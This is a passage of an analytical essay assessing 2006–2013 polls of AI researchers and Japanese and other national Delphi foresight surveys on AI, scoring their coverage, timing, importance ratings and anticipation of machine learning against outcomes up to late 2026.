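Most experts in the national exercises came from broad fields such as computing, electronics or medicine. If the exercises neglected machine learning because the organisers asked the wrong people, specialists in AI should have done better. Four polls taken between 2006 and 2013 allow a rough check of this. Their main question was when machines would match people at nearly everything, but the polls also contain some evidence about how researchers expected this to happen.

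### A vote at Dartmouth in 2006

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer workshop there that gave AI its name. Over three days the audience used wireless voting devices to answer 39 multiple-choice questions. The organisers didn't publish the results, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes three of the questions with their answers.

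One poll question asked when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, six said within 10 years, three said 11 to 25 years, fourteen said 26 to 50 years, fifty said more than 50 years, and fifty said never. About 81% therefore did not expect this before 2056.

It is unclear how many of these voters were experts. The attendees included every living participant of the 1956 workshop, but also a group of graduate students funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *AI@50 Survey*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, reports a suggestion that many voters were probably students. It adds that some may have thought the question included consciousness. If so, someone who expected machines to do every job without being conscious could reasonably have voted "never".

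The other two questions asked when scientists would understand the brain well enough for engineers to simulate human thought. One was about the brain's basic mental steps and the other about its architecture. Of the 110 people who voted on architecture, 54% said it would take more than 50 years or never happen. Both questions were based on simulating thought by studying the brain, the route that Britain's Cognitive Systems project had recommended.

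The audience had heard about other approaches. Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, told the conference that statistical methods had taken over his field because they worked. Simon Osindero, who worked with Hinton to revive deep networks that year, spoke about more powerful neural networks.

### Enthusiasts in Washington in 2009

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle roughly the whole range of tasks people can. In the 2000s a small group of researchers adopted the term to distinguish their aim from work on single tasks. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at the group's conference in March 2009. Seventeen of them were doing AI research, and the sample included six doctoral students and a patent attorney. The response rate is unknown, and the answers weren't anonymous.

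Respondents to the questionnaire gave a best guess and a range of dates for when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing people altogether. The median years for a 50% chance were 2030 for third-grade problem solving, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-quality science.

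The respondents behind these medians disagreed a lot. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post named after the article, Elhefnawy (2010) counted 15 of the 21 as expecting a program to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. A significant share thought AI would never surpass people.

Respondents also considered what would happen if governments or companies spent $100 billion a year on AGI. Their forecast dates moved by only a few years, although according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a typo changed the sum to $1 billion on some forms. Many believed progress needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several feared that big budgets would turn researchers into administrators. They were partly right, since eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, but turning it into a chatbot that could discuss almost anything took enormous computing power, which companies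 had to buy.

### Oxford, 2011 to 2013

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, ran the other two polls. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, at the institute's conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those needing scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. They asked respondents by what year they would assign a "10%/50%/90% chance" of its development, assuming no global catastrophe.

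The median year for a 50% chance was 2050. The middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people thought such a machine impossible. Only eight of the 35 gave AI or robotics as their field, another eight gave computer science or engineering, and six were philosophers.

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll of their own between November 2012 and May 2013. They approached about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses, counting anyone who belonged to two groups twice. They asked about a machine able to do "most human professions" at least as well as an ordinary person, avoiding the phrase "human-level" because it annoyed some researchers. Respondents chose the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that such a machine would exist, assuming no major disruption to science.

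The table compares the median years from the three polls that asked for probabilities. The 2009 figures are for the Turing test.

| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | unknown | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
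| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Across all four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. The AGI group, which supplied 42% of the responses, also had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The combined figure therefore depends on how many people from each group replied.

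### The methods they expected to work

The 2009 questionnaire offered neural networks, probability theory, uncertain logic, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, mathematical theory, nonlinear dynamical systems, and a design combining several of these. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the study, reports that a majority preferred the combination. Among the single techniques, probability theory had the most support, though not much. That preference deserves some credit, since many learning programs of the time were built on probability theory. But respondents who chose the combination didn't indicate which technique would contribute most.

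Sandberg and Bostrom asked how closely the first human-level machine would resemble the brain, but not which techniques it would use. Eight of 32 respondents expected something very close to biology, such as whole brain emulation, which copies a brain's structure into software. Twelve expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one, related to the brain "as birds are to planes". Saito had used the same comparison in his commentary on Japan's 2005 survey. Today's language models are hard to place in this scheme because their neural networks were partly inspired by the brain, but engineers have developed them with little regard for biology.

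On the same form, respondents were asked for a milestone that would signal human-level AI within five years. Ten of the 24 published answers mentioned matching an animal or emulating a brain, with mice, rats, dogs, crows and monkeys among the candidates. Nobody suggested a program that had learned from a huge collection of text.

Müller and Bostrom's question on methods is the most useful of the three. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to what they called high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose any number of 17 options.

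| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Embodied systems | 35% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 33% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29% |
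| Logic-based systems | 21% |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% |

An integrated cognitive architecture is a single design with parts for functions such as memory, perception and planning. Embodied systems learn or act through a physical body. The list had no entry for machine learning, so respondents who favored it had to choose among its component methods.

The three ingredients behind the 2012 ImageNet result were neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware. Each got between 36% and 40%, but the published totals don't show how many people ticked all three. If the choices had been unrelated, the share would have been:

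0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355 = 0.052, or about 5%

The true figure was probably higher, since people who tick one box tend to tick others, but at most 36% can have chosen the whole combination. Cognitive science, the most popular answer, has contributed fairly little to the systems that now write text and code.

The poll also came late. Müller and Bostrom sent the first questionnaires a month after the Toronto team's ImageNet win and wrote to the most-cited authors in May 2013. By then neural networks had been improving commercial speech recognisers for at least a year, so the 40% figure isn't much evidence of foresight.

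Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups in the choice of methods, except that 46% of AGI researchers ticked whole brain emulation and none of the most-cited authors did. With only 29 replies from those authors, the survey could have missed a real difference over neural networks. If 40% of such authors favoured them, samples of that size would often show anything from 22% to 58%. The most-cited authors were also older than the average academic, because Müller and Bostrom chose them by citations over all years, which favours people who made their names with earlier methods.

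The methods respondents chose had no relevant connection with the dates they forecast. Those who chose neural networks, for example, apparently didn't expect the machine any sooner than those who chose cognitive science.

Müller and Bostrom's figure of 2.6% for Bayesian nets, a way of reasoning with probabilities, is probably a misprint. All the other percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 169 respondents, but 2.6% doesn't, whereas 26.0% would be 44 people. If 26.0% is correct, Bayesian nets, which can also learn from data, were ten times as popular as the printed figure implies.

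### Why the dates are hard to score

AI researchers forecast when a machine would be able to do nearly everything, while the national surveys covered narrower technologies such as translating telephones and driverless cars. Most of the dates the researchers gave are still in the future. It is also hard to say what would count as such a machine. General-purpose AI in late 2026 does a large part of the work in many office professions, but it can't replace a nurse or a plumber. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should have explained what they meant by "most professions", which could mean most job titles or the jobs most people do.

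Probabilities add another complication. Suppose the machine arrives in 2028, and take a respondent who gave the combined median answers of 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040. If the chance rises evenly between those years, the respondent's probability for 2028 is:

10 + 40 × (2028 − 2022) ÷ (2040 − 2022) = 23%

An event with a 23% chance isn't very surprising when it happens. A single arrival date isn't enough to judge whether these probabilities were good, whereas dozens of dated topics can show whether a panel tended to be early or late.

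The 2009 milestones are easier to score because some are closer to ordinary tasks. In 2019 Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in a New York eighth-grade science exam. In 2023 GPT-4 did well in university entrance exams. The 50% year for the third-grade milestone, 2030, was therefore 7 to 11 years too late (+7 to +11). One respondent had predicted that a program with better language processing might pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child, which is a fair description of Aristo.

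In a 2025 Turing test at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This was fifteen years before the median date (+15) but within the respondents' range of 2020 to 2075. A strict assessor could reject the result because the test was short. When respondents to the 2009 poll asked, its organisers told them to think of an hour-long test, which gives a questioner far more chances to expose a program.

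These errors are the opposite of those made by Japan's 2005 respondents, whose dates for AI were about eight years too early on a strict reading. People working on general AI gave a median date for a machine to hold a convincing conversation that was too late, even though most of their colleagues considered them wildly optimistic.

### Who chose to answer

AI Impacts (2015) points out that people are more likely to join a field if they expect it to succeed, and a conference on AGI attracts people with that expectation. The effect showed at the 2011 AGI conference, where nearly half of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. At Dartmouth in 2006, fewer than a fifth of voters expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within fifty years. The Dartmouth question was more demanding, so the difference isn't entirely due to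 who attended.

Sceptics can also opt out of a survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that others had stayed silent for the same reason, so they picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by email. Only three then answered, too few to show whether sceptics had been more likely to stay silent. Two were from the group of most-cited authors and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's median. The third, from the philosophy conference, expected it later than that group's median.

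In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review for an American grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2015) considers the poll of most-cited authors the best available because it chose AI scientists by an objective measure instead of by conference attendance. But 71 of the 100 scientists polled didn't reply.

A contributor to *Superintelligence reading group 2 forecasting AI*, an online discussion, argued that the polls were still useful because the bias was probably a few decades at most and in a known direction. If enthusiasts' dates are too early, readers can treat them as the earliest plausible ones. But an official who used the 2009 milestones this way, treating 2040 as the earliest likely year for a machine that converses like a person, would have been badly unprepared in 2025. Selection may well have made the group more optimistic than other researchers, but that doesn't mean the group was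 too optimistic about AI.

### Did technical knowledge help?

Asking AI researchers probably helped somewhat in anticipating the mechanism. Müller and Bostrom's list included neural networks and large datasets, and more than a third of respondents selected each, whereas none of the 75 information topics in Japan's 2005 survey mentioned learning from data. But Müller and Bostrom drew up their list from many sources and attached little significance to the particular options, so the better coverage is partly due to them rather than their respondents. More AI researchers on a national panel might have put machine learning on the questionnaire, but these answers give no reason to think it would have ranked first.

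Muehlhauser suggests that even specialists would struggle to predict which design will succeed, because people will pay for any design that provides the capability they want, such as cheaper computing. This demand makes the capability easier to predict than the design.

Specialists also thought more about the effects of a machine with general intelligence. In 2009, one respondent expected computers to do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for "pennies an hour" within thirty years. The European studies and the American report on disruptive technologies had hardly considered those professions. However, this was one person's comment, and the forecast runs until 2039.

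It is much less clear that technical knowledge improved the dates. The most-cited AI authors and the participants in the philosophy conference, most of whom did no technical work, gave median dates only two years apart. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for one forecast that could be checked a month later, the probability that IBM's Watson computer would beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. Philosophers were the most doubtful, at 50%, and academics from other fields the most confident, at 70%, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. AI and computing specialists had no detectable advantage, though there were so few of them that only a large one would have shown.

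A fair comparison would have asked AI researchers and a national panel about the same topics. Nobody did this with Japan's lists, and large surveys of AI researchers only began to include dozens of nearer-term tasks in 2016.

The closest substitute is an informal poll that the economist Robin Hanson began in 2012. He asked roughly ten AI experts how far their specialities had advanced towards human ability in the previous twenty years. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), most answers were below 10%. At 10% every twenty years, going all the way to human ability would take two centuries. Of the six experts who also said whether progress was speeding up, only one thought it was.

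## Which methods and panels missed machine learning, and why

Most of these exercises included some of what AI now does, and several gave tolerable dates. They were worst at identifying the mechanism, since few people named learning from data and almost nobody treated it as important in its own right. Where the table gives two timing errors, the first is the median error in years on the lenient reading and the second is the median on the strict reading.

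| Exercise | Coverage | Timing | Importance | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2001 | Narrow: five "AI" topics, mostly machines for one job | No forecast years for the five | Low: 47 to 59 out of 100 | Not named in the five |
| Japan, 2005 | Broad: 23 of 75 information topics | −1 / −8 | Below average: 49, against 57 for the other information topics | Not named |
| Japan, 2010 | Fair: about 25 of 307 topics in four panels | +2.5 / −3 | Mixed: good ratings for practical tools, but no place among the priorities for the eight scored topics | One translation topic |
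| UK Cognitive Systems, 2002–2003 | Good, except for writing and mathematics | Four of nine applications on time | High | Partial: driving, but not language or pictures |
| EU ambient intelligence stories, 2001 | Good for personal assistants | −2 / −13 | High | Partial: a few devices that learn |
| EU FISTERA project, 2002–2005 | AI in the database but not among the survey's twelve areas of use | No dates that can be scored | Low: not among seven "attractors" | Only in another group's count of publications |
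| US, CIA panel, 2001 | Image understanding only | Good: by 2015 | High: top tier | Not named |
| US, RAND, 2006 | No separate entry | None for AI | Not rated | Not named |
| US, National Intelligence Council, 2008 | AI only as a part of other technologies | Right about household robots | Low: not among the final six | Not named |
| Germany, 2007–2009 | Indirect, through human-technology cooperation | None | Unclear | Not named |
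| South Korea, 2010–2011 | Fair: about nine of 55 information topics | Six of six at least partly true, but with a deadline of 2035 | Not scored | Named in two topics |
| Polls of AI researchers, 2006–2013 | Human-level AI, but few narrower tasks | Mostly not yet due; two milestones 7 to 15 years late | Not scored | Partial: 40% ticked neural networks, 36% large datasets |

The 2005 score for the object-recognition topic is somewhat uncertain. We scored it against a threshold of 99.9%, but Toshitaka Tsuda's commentary in NISTEP's full report gives only 90%. The best ImageNet programs passed 90% in 2014, the forecast year, if we allow them five guesses per image. With the 90% threshold, the topic's strict error is zero, but the strict median for all eleven topics stays at −8.

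No two of these exercises differed in only one respect, so comparing them can't prove what caused an omission. The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations. If an exercise lacked a supposed cause and its experts still overlooked machine learning, that cause can't explain every omission.

### Who wrote the topics

About 170 committee members wrote the 858 topics of Japan's 2005 survey, and more than 2,200 people then answered them. No committee had listed machine learning, so respondents who expected major advances in it could not give a date for them. This is the best-documented of the causes because it follows directly from the survey's procedure.

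Machine learning was omitted even though people involved in the survey knew about it. The information field included an area called "new principles" for ideas too difficult for the rest of the questionnaire. In his commentary on this area for NISTEP, Jun Adachi described artificial intelligence as a once-fashionable subject whose researchers had hoped to learn from the human brain. He observed that the "intelligent" information systems of the day often worked quite differently from people, and gave statistical learning from large amounts of data as an example. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to close the gap between the two approaches, and he expected this to become a subject for research.

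So at least one person close to the panel had seen the method that would matter most and discussed it in print in May 2005. But the topics in his area did not include statistical learning, though they did include a general-purpose quantum computer and a way of using gravitational waves to talk to people deep underground.

The Delphi format may have kept machine learning out. A Delphi topic needs an event that hasn't happened yet, and by 2004 engineers were already using statistical learning in speech recognisers and spam filters. It would later work far better and do many more things, but that kind of improvement is hard to write as a single dated event. The organisers could still include technologies that already existed. For electronic money, they asked only when it would spread. A committee could similarly have asked when most new software for speech and pictures would get its abilities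 from training.

Adachi wrote that after a major discovery, basic research goes on for a long time until something triggers rapid development. This description also fits neural networks well. By that account, the major discovery in neural networks was already twenty years old in 2005, and the trigger had not yet come. He thought technologies in the later stage were comparatively easy to forecast, which turned out to be optimistic.

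The committee's choice of topics explains why Japan's respondents were silent on machine learning, but the British and American experts had no such committee. The British specialists wrote long reviews in their own words, and the project's organisers still concluded that computer scientists should learn from brain scientists. The American analysts drew up their own candidates and treated AI as a component of robots. Respondents could rate a method only if it was listed, but listing it didn't guarantee a high rating. When Müller and Bostrom listed neural networks and large datasets, cognitive science got more votes than either.

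### Would more expert respondents have done better?

Respondents to the 2005 survey rated their own expertise on every topic. In the information field, an average of 6% claimed high expertise, 21% moderate and 73% low. The field had 144 respondents, so a typical topic had at most nine who claimed high expertise, and the shogi topic had two.

Low expertise could well pull ratings toward the middle. Respondents gave the "new principles" area middling marks for its likely effects, and Adachi suspected that many didn't know and so chose an average answer. If people treat other unfamiliar subjects the same way, a method that few of them understand will rarely be rated very important, whatever its prospects.

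NISTEP was more worried about the opposite problem, that specialists overrate their own fields, so it ran a second questionnaire in which people rated areas outside their field. Each area received an average of 760 answers from outsiders and 182 from its own specialists. As expected, the specialists usually predicted larger benefits, although the two groups' predictions were closer for the decade after 2015.

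The analysts then picked out the areas with the largest expected effects on knowledge, the economy and society. They chose 62 of the 130 areas based on the specialists' answers and 56 based on the outsiders' answers, with 39 in both groups. The area that dealt most directly with AI, "support for human thinking", qualified only on the outsiders' answers. So did high-productivity computing, which included the shogi topic, and software for large networks, which included object recognition and the automatic building of applications.

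The comparison shows that a ministry choosing between fields would have got a different ranking for AI depending on whom it asked. It doesn't show that outsiders saw the value of AI and computer specialists didn't, because the top group ranks areas against each other and a different set of specialists marked each field. Eight of the 23 areas that only specialists put in the group concerned space, the oceans or the Earth. If space scientists gave their own work very high marks, they could push computing areas out of the group even if computer scientists rated those areas highly.

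NISTEP also recalculated the specialists' scores so that outsiders' opinions counted for a third. This brought four new areas into the top group, none of them in computing: hydrogen energy, the global environment, traffic safety and safety in cities.

The second questionnaire covered only areas, not dates, so we can't tell from it whether specialists would have predicted dates for the AI topics more accurately than everyone else.

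Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, analysed Japan's fifth survey, whose respondents ranged from specialists to people with little knowledge of the subject. They concluded that the results would be more reliable if the groups consisted only of experts. Most of the survey's forecast dates were still in the future in 1997, so they couldn't have based this conclusion on how many forecasts had come true.

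Applying the advice to AI in 2005 would have left very few people. The two shogi experts rated their topic "moderate" and "low", much like everyone else. In the 2010 survey, however, specialists were less dismissive of films made on a computer and of scripts written from films than other respondents were. The polls of AI researchers, which come closest to an all-expert survey, anticipated the mechanism somewhat better than Japan's panels did. These cases suggest that expertise helps people recognise a promising method, but they give no sign that it improves the dates people predict.

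### Age and employer

An ageing panel is an obvious possible reason for missing machine learning, because young researchers have less invested in old methods. Of the 144 respondents in the information field in 2005, twelve were in their thirties, none was younger, and three were women, even though the panels had been told to recommend more women and more people in their thirties and forties.

According to NISTEP, only 8% of respondents to the 2010 survey were in their thirties or younger, and 29% worked for companies. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that about 30% of respondents to the next survey, in September 2014, were under 40.

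| Survey | Respondents under 40 | Respondents from companies | Topics with "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10% | 31% | 5 |
| 2005 | 11% | 27% | 1 |
| 2010 | 8% | 29% | 0 |
| 2015 (answers from 2014) | 30% | 36%, including "other" | 6 |

The last row seems to be good evidence that the respondents' youth mattered. The first three rows support that theory less, because the number of AI topics fell from five to none while the share of young respondents hardly changed.

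Younger respondents also can't have put AI back on the list in 2014, because committees chose the topics before anyone responded. Respondents could have affected only the dates and ratings. To tell whether age influenced the choice of topics, we would need the ages of the committee members, and the respondents' ages are a poor substitute.

Too many other things changed between the 2010 and 2014 surveys to isolate one cause. By September 2014 a deep network had won the ImageNet contest, and large technology companies were hiring the people who built such networks. The organisers had made artificial intelligence one of twelve named subdivisions of the information field. They recruited respondents through more than a hundred academic societies and associations and let them choose online which subdivisions to answer. Half chose only one, whereas in 2010 respondents had answered between 40% and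 70% of the topics in their field. The 2014 respondents therefore probably knew more about the topics for which they forecast dates, although the share claiming high expertise rose by only about five percentage points.

AI's return to fashion could explain all of this even if age had no effect. It gave committees a reason to list AI, attracted younger people into the subject and made older ones take it seriously. To separate age from fashion, NISTEP could compare how people under 40 and over 60 rated the same topics in the same year. That would test only the ratings, not the choice of topics, because nobody asked a young committee and an old one to write separate lists.

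The ImageNet team doesn't fit a simple explanation based on age. Two of its three members were students, but the third, Hinton, was 64 and had worked on neural networks for decades.

Respondents' employers are an even weaker explanation. If contact with industry helped, the information field should have done well in 2005, because 47% of its respondents worked for companies, against 27% for the survey as a whole. In 2014, when AI was back on the list, that share was lower, at 40%. The kind of company may matter more than the number of company employees. A maker of telephone exchanges and an internet search company had different reasons to care about learning from data, but the published figures group them together.

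### What the second round changed

A Delphi survey, unlike an ordinary poll, repeats its questions. Yokoo and Koshiba measured the effect of this repetition on the 932 topics of the 2014 survey. In September, 4,309 people answered the questionnaire. In October, the organisers showed them the results and asked again, and 1,933 replied. The median forecast date moved later on about 20% of the topics, typically by two or three years, and the range of the middle half of answers narrowed on about half of all topics.

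Respondents left about 85% of their dates for technological realization unchanged, and moved 11% towards the most common answer and 5% away from it.

Forecasts became more cautious in the second round partly because some of the optimists dropped out. When Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round answers of those who left with those who stayed, the median dates differed by more than a year on about half of the topics, and the people who stayed tended to expect technologies later. Many topics had few answers, so the difference was statistically significant on only about a tenth of all topics. But among people who answered both rounds, the median moved later on only 16% of the topics and earlier on 8%.

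These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether accuracy also improved. Nobody could have measured accuracy in 2016, because hardly any of the predicted dates had arrived. A proper test would compare the medians from both rounds with what happened.

Another round would probably have improved the AI forecasts only slightly. If it had moved all the 2005 AI dates two years later, the median error would have gone from −8 to −6 years on the strict reading of the topics and from −1 to +1 on the lenient one. Only the strict reading shows an improvement, and the choice of reading changes the median error by seven years, far more than the extra round would.

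Narrower ranges make a forecast look more certain, which can do harm if the median is wrong. The second round of the 2005 survey cut the range for technological realization to 65% of its first-round width on average, and to 72% in the information field. NISTEP suggested that some of this narrowing came from the design of the form, which offered ten-year periods for later dates where previous surveys had used five-year ones.

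The average importance score barely changed in 2005, but the highest score rose from 92 to 98 and the lowest fell from 24 to 22. Fifty-six topics gained at least ten points, and at least ten of those concerned earthquakes or other natural disasters. A destructive earthquake had struck Niigata in October 2004, and the Indian Ocean tsunami followed in December, during the second round. Respondents were probably reacting to the news as well as to each other, and no AI event in those months could have had a similar effect.

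Repeating survey rounds can also hide a far-sighted minority. Yokoo and Koshiba give an example from 1986, when some respondents to a Japanese survey wrote comments suggesting that high-temperature superconductors might come early, a few months before physicists discovered them. The combined result couldn't reflect these comments. Partly for that reason, NISTEP based its main analysis of the 2014 survey on the first round.

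Dissent of this kind is common, though, and most of it doesn't turn out to be right. Researchers at the Institute for Future Engineering found that, on the environment and energy topics of the 2005 survey, about 40% of respondents gave a date outside the period in which the average forecast fell. They proposed studying why the optimists and pessimists differed from the rest. That seems sensible, since a ministry can't act on the dissenters' forecasts without knowing their reasons.

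The committees fixed the topics before the first round, so a far-sighted minority could not dissent about machine learning if it was not on the list. Repeating the rounds was therefore not the main reason the surveys missed it. The American analysts and the British reviewers held no second round, and they did no better at anticipating machine learning.

### Three topics and one method

Japan's respondents gave separate expected dates for three technologies: 2010 for a system that answers questions from the web, 2014 for one that recognises diverse objects and 2017 for a telephone that translates in real time. They were not asked what success with one would mean for the other two, although a single general-purpose AI product now answers questions, interprets pictures and translates speech.

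The published dates can't reveal such a connection even if respondents had it in mind. Suppose each of the three technologies has a 30% chance of arriving by a certain year. If the three have nothing to do with each other, the chance that all of them arrive by then is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or about 3%

If all three technologies depend entirely on one breakthrough, they arrive together or not at all, and the chance that all three arrive is 30%. A Delphi survey would report the same three forecasts if the technologies were independent. But a ministry is ten times as likely to face all three at once if they share a breakthrough, and money spent on the common method would then pay off three times.

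Respondents dated each topic separately, so they gave different dates for nearly the same technology. They expected a translating telephone in 2017, a wearable translator in 2013 (in the electronics field) and a portable device that interprets speech in 2012 (in the social technology field). NISTEP had left overlapping topics in place, so nobody had to reconcile the three dates.

One question in the 2005 questionnaire could have captured a general method. Respondents rated how much each area would contribute to progress in other fields. For the ten years from 2016, "support for human thinking" scored 7.1 out of 10, fourth among the nine information areas. Large-scale information processing and ubiquitous networking both scored 7.6, and information security scored 7.3.

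That score is respectable, but it is a poor measure of expectations for machine learning. NISTEP describes AI in this area as an attempt to reproduce or assist human intelligence using knowledge of how the brain thinks and judges. Someone who expected statistical learning to transform biology or translation had no good reason to rate the area highly. Object recognition and shogi were in other areas, which were scored separately.

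Forecasters had known about the general problem for decades. In the 1960s, Gordon and Helmer developed cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how much one event would raise or lower the chances of others. This method could have linked the three topics, but only if the experts knew what the topics had in common. An expert who expected object recognition to come from a store of facts about chairs and cars would have had little reason to think it would help translation.

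FISTERA looked for technologies that would speed up many others and still missed AI, so looking for connections isn't enough by itself. Japan's surveys gave each topic its own forecast date, which explains why a reader couldn't see that translation, vision and speech might advance together, but not why so few experts expected them to.

### How AI compares with other technology forecasts

The surveys' record on AI looks worse if experts are usually good at predicting when technologies will arrive, and earlier results suggest they are fairly good at short range. In 2004, NISTEP checked the topics of Japan's first four surveys. In three of them, about 90% of the topics forecast for the following ten years had come true at least partly. The share fell to 80% for forecasts of 11 to 15 years, 70% for 16 to 20 years, 50% for 21 to 25 years and 30% for longer forecasts.

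Some of that decline is built into the method. A topic that experts in 1971 forecast for 1980 had another 24 years to come true before the 2004 check, while one forecast for 2000 had only four. The figures therefore measure whether a technology had arrived by 2004, not whether it arrived on time. They also include partial successes, so they are closer to the lenient reading than to the strict one.

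The AI topics of 2005 don't follow the usual pattern, in which near-term forecasts are more reliable. On the strict reading, the seven topics that respondents expected by 2015 have a median error of −9 years, while the four with later dates have a median of −4. This difference is also partly an illusion, because in late 2026 a topic forecast for 2025 can't yet be more than a year or so overdue. Still, a ministry that trusted the near-term forecasts would have been misled, because the topics that respondents thought were close included writing stories and building software, which turned out to need methods that didn't exist yet.

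Computing experts were seldom too cautious. In the fourth survey, life scientists had forecast 34 topics for 2005 or later, and half of them had come true at least partly by 2004. In information, electronics and software, only three of 18 such topics had. Before 2005, the surprises in computing were seldom listed technologies that arrived early. This fits the later experience with AI, where the main surprise was a method that no survey topic covered.

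Britain's first foresight programme included a Delphi survey in the 1990s. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the experts' estimates, but it was published three years before the ImageNet result, too early to judge what the respondents had expected of modern AI.

Quantitative methods have generally forecast technology more accurately than qualitative ones such as expert opinion, yet nearly every exercise in the first table relied on opinion. Of the small exceptions, Sharpe's extrapolation of computing power poorly predicted what computers would be able to do, but the count of scientific publications that FISTERA borrowed did identify learning techniques as an active field.

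One such success is weak evidence that counting papers works, and the number of papers can also rise during a fad. An official could not have predicted from the count that learning techniques would one day write computer programs. But counting papers did identify those techniques without a committee first having to judge them promising.

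## What the record implies for AI forecasts made today

Japan still runs its Delphi survey, but other groups now forecast AI as well. They poll thousands of AI researchers, question a standing panel every month, or extend a measured trend into the future. We can already compare some of their forecasts with what happened, so we can check these too for coverage, timing, importance and mechanism.

### Japan's 2025 survey

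Japan's twelfth survey looks ahead to 2055. Expert panels in eight fields chose about 836 topics, according to NISTEP's invitation to respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024. The second, open only to people who had answered the first, was to end in mid-September. NISTEP published the results in May 2025.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa count 44 topics that mention AI, against none in 2010. They classify only 16 of these under electronics, communications and information. The other 28 deal with medicine, farming, building, disasters and other subjects. Kishimoto and Tomizawa list importance scores but no forecast years, so readers can't compare forecast dates with actual ones, but they can still see which topics have been overtaken by events.

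| Topic | Importance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating work with AI and halving working hours | 86 | Not achieved |
| General-purpose AI at least as good as experts | 79 | Partly: ahead of most experts in mathematics and much coding, weaker where success is hard to check |
| Measures to deal with a "singularity", when AI surpasses people | 78 | Too vague to score, since any law on advanced AI might count |
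| AI that explains its judgements and the grounds for them | 76 | Partly: chatbots give reasons, which don't always match how they reached the answer |
| A personal AI that acts as home doctor, tutor, trainer and secretary | 76 | Overtaken on a lenient reading: people use one chatbot for all four |
| AI that proposes procedures for scientific experiments | 73 | Overtaken: Google's AI co-scientist did this in February 2025 |
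| AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment | 72 | Overtaken on a lenient reading in 2009, by Adam, a robot in Wales that studied yeast genes |

Two of these topics were out of date before NISTEP published anything. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, as the second round was closing, so nearly all of NISTEP's respondents must have answered without having seen a reasoning model. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up at about the time they appeared.

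The scores for the AI topics average about 79, but they can't be compared directly with the average of 49 for comparable topics in 2005 because the scales differ. By 2019, NISTEP was offering five options from "very high" to "very low" and asking how much a topic mattered to Japan for a desirable society in thirty years' time. Comparisons within the 2025 list are safer. General-purpose AI that matches experts scored no higher than the average AI topic, and lower than AI that compares designs for infrastructure (86) or supports policymaking (85), although a machine that matched experts at everything could presumably do both of those jobs. Some respondents may have marked it down because they feared it, which would be reasonable when the question was about a desirable society. The lowest score, 63, went to a personal AI dedicated to each individual, which is fairly close to what most people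 who use AI today are using.

Most of the 44 topics assume AI will exist without specifying how it will work, but two specify quantum methods. AI that uses far less power through quantum machine learning scored 81, two points more than general-purpose AI, and a large quantum neural network scored 69. No leading AI product runs on a quantum computer in late 2026. These two topics may still be realized, but they resemble the DNA computer on South Korea's list more than the language models on it.

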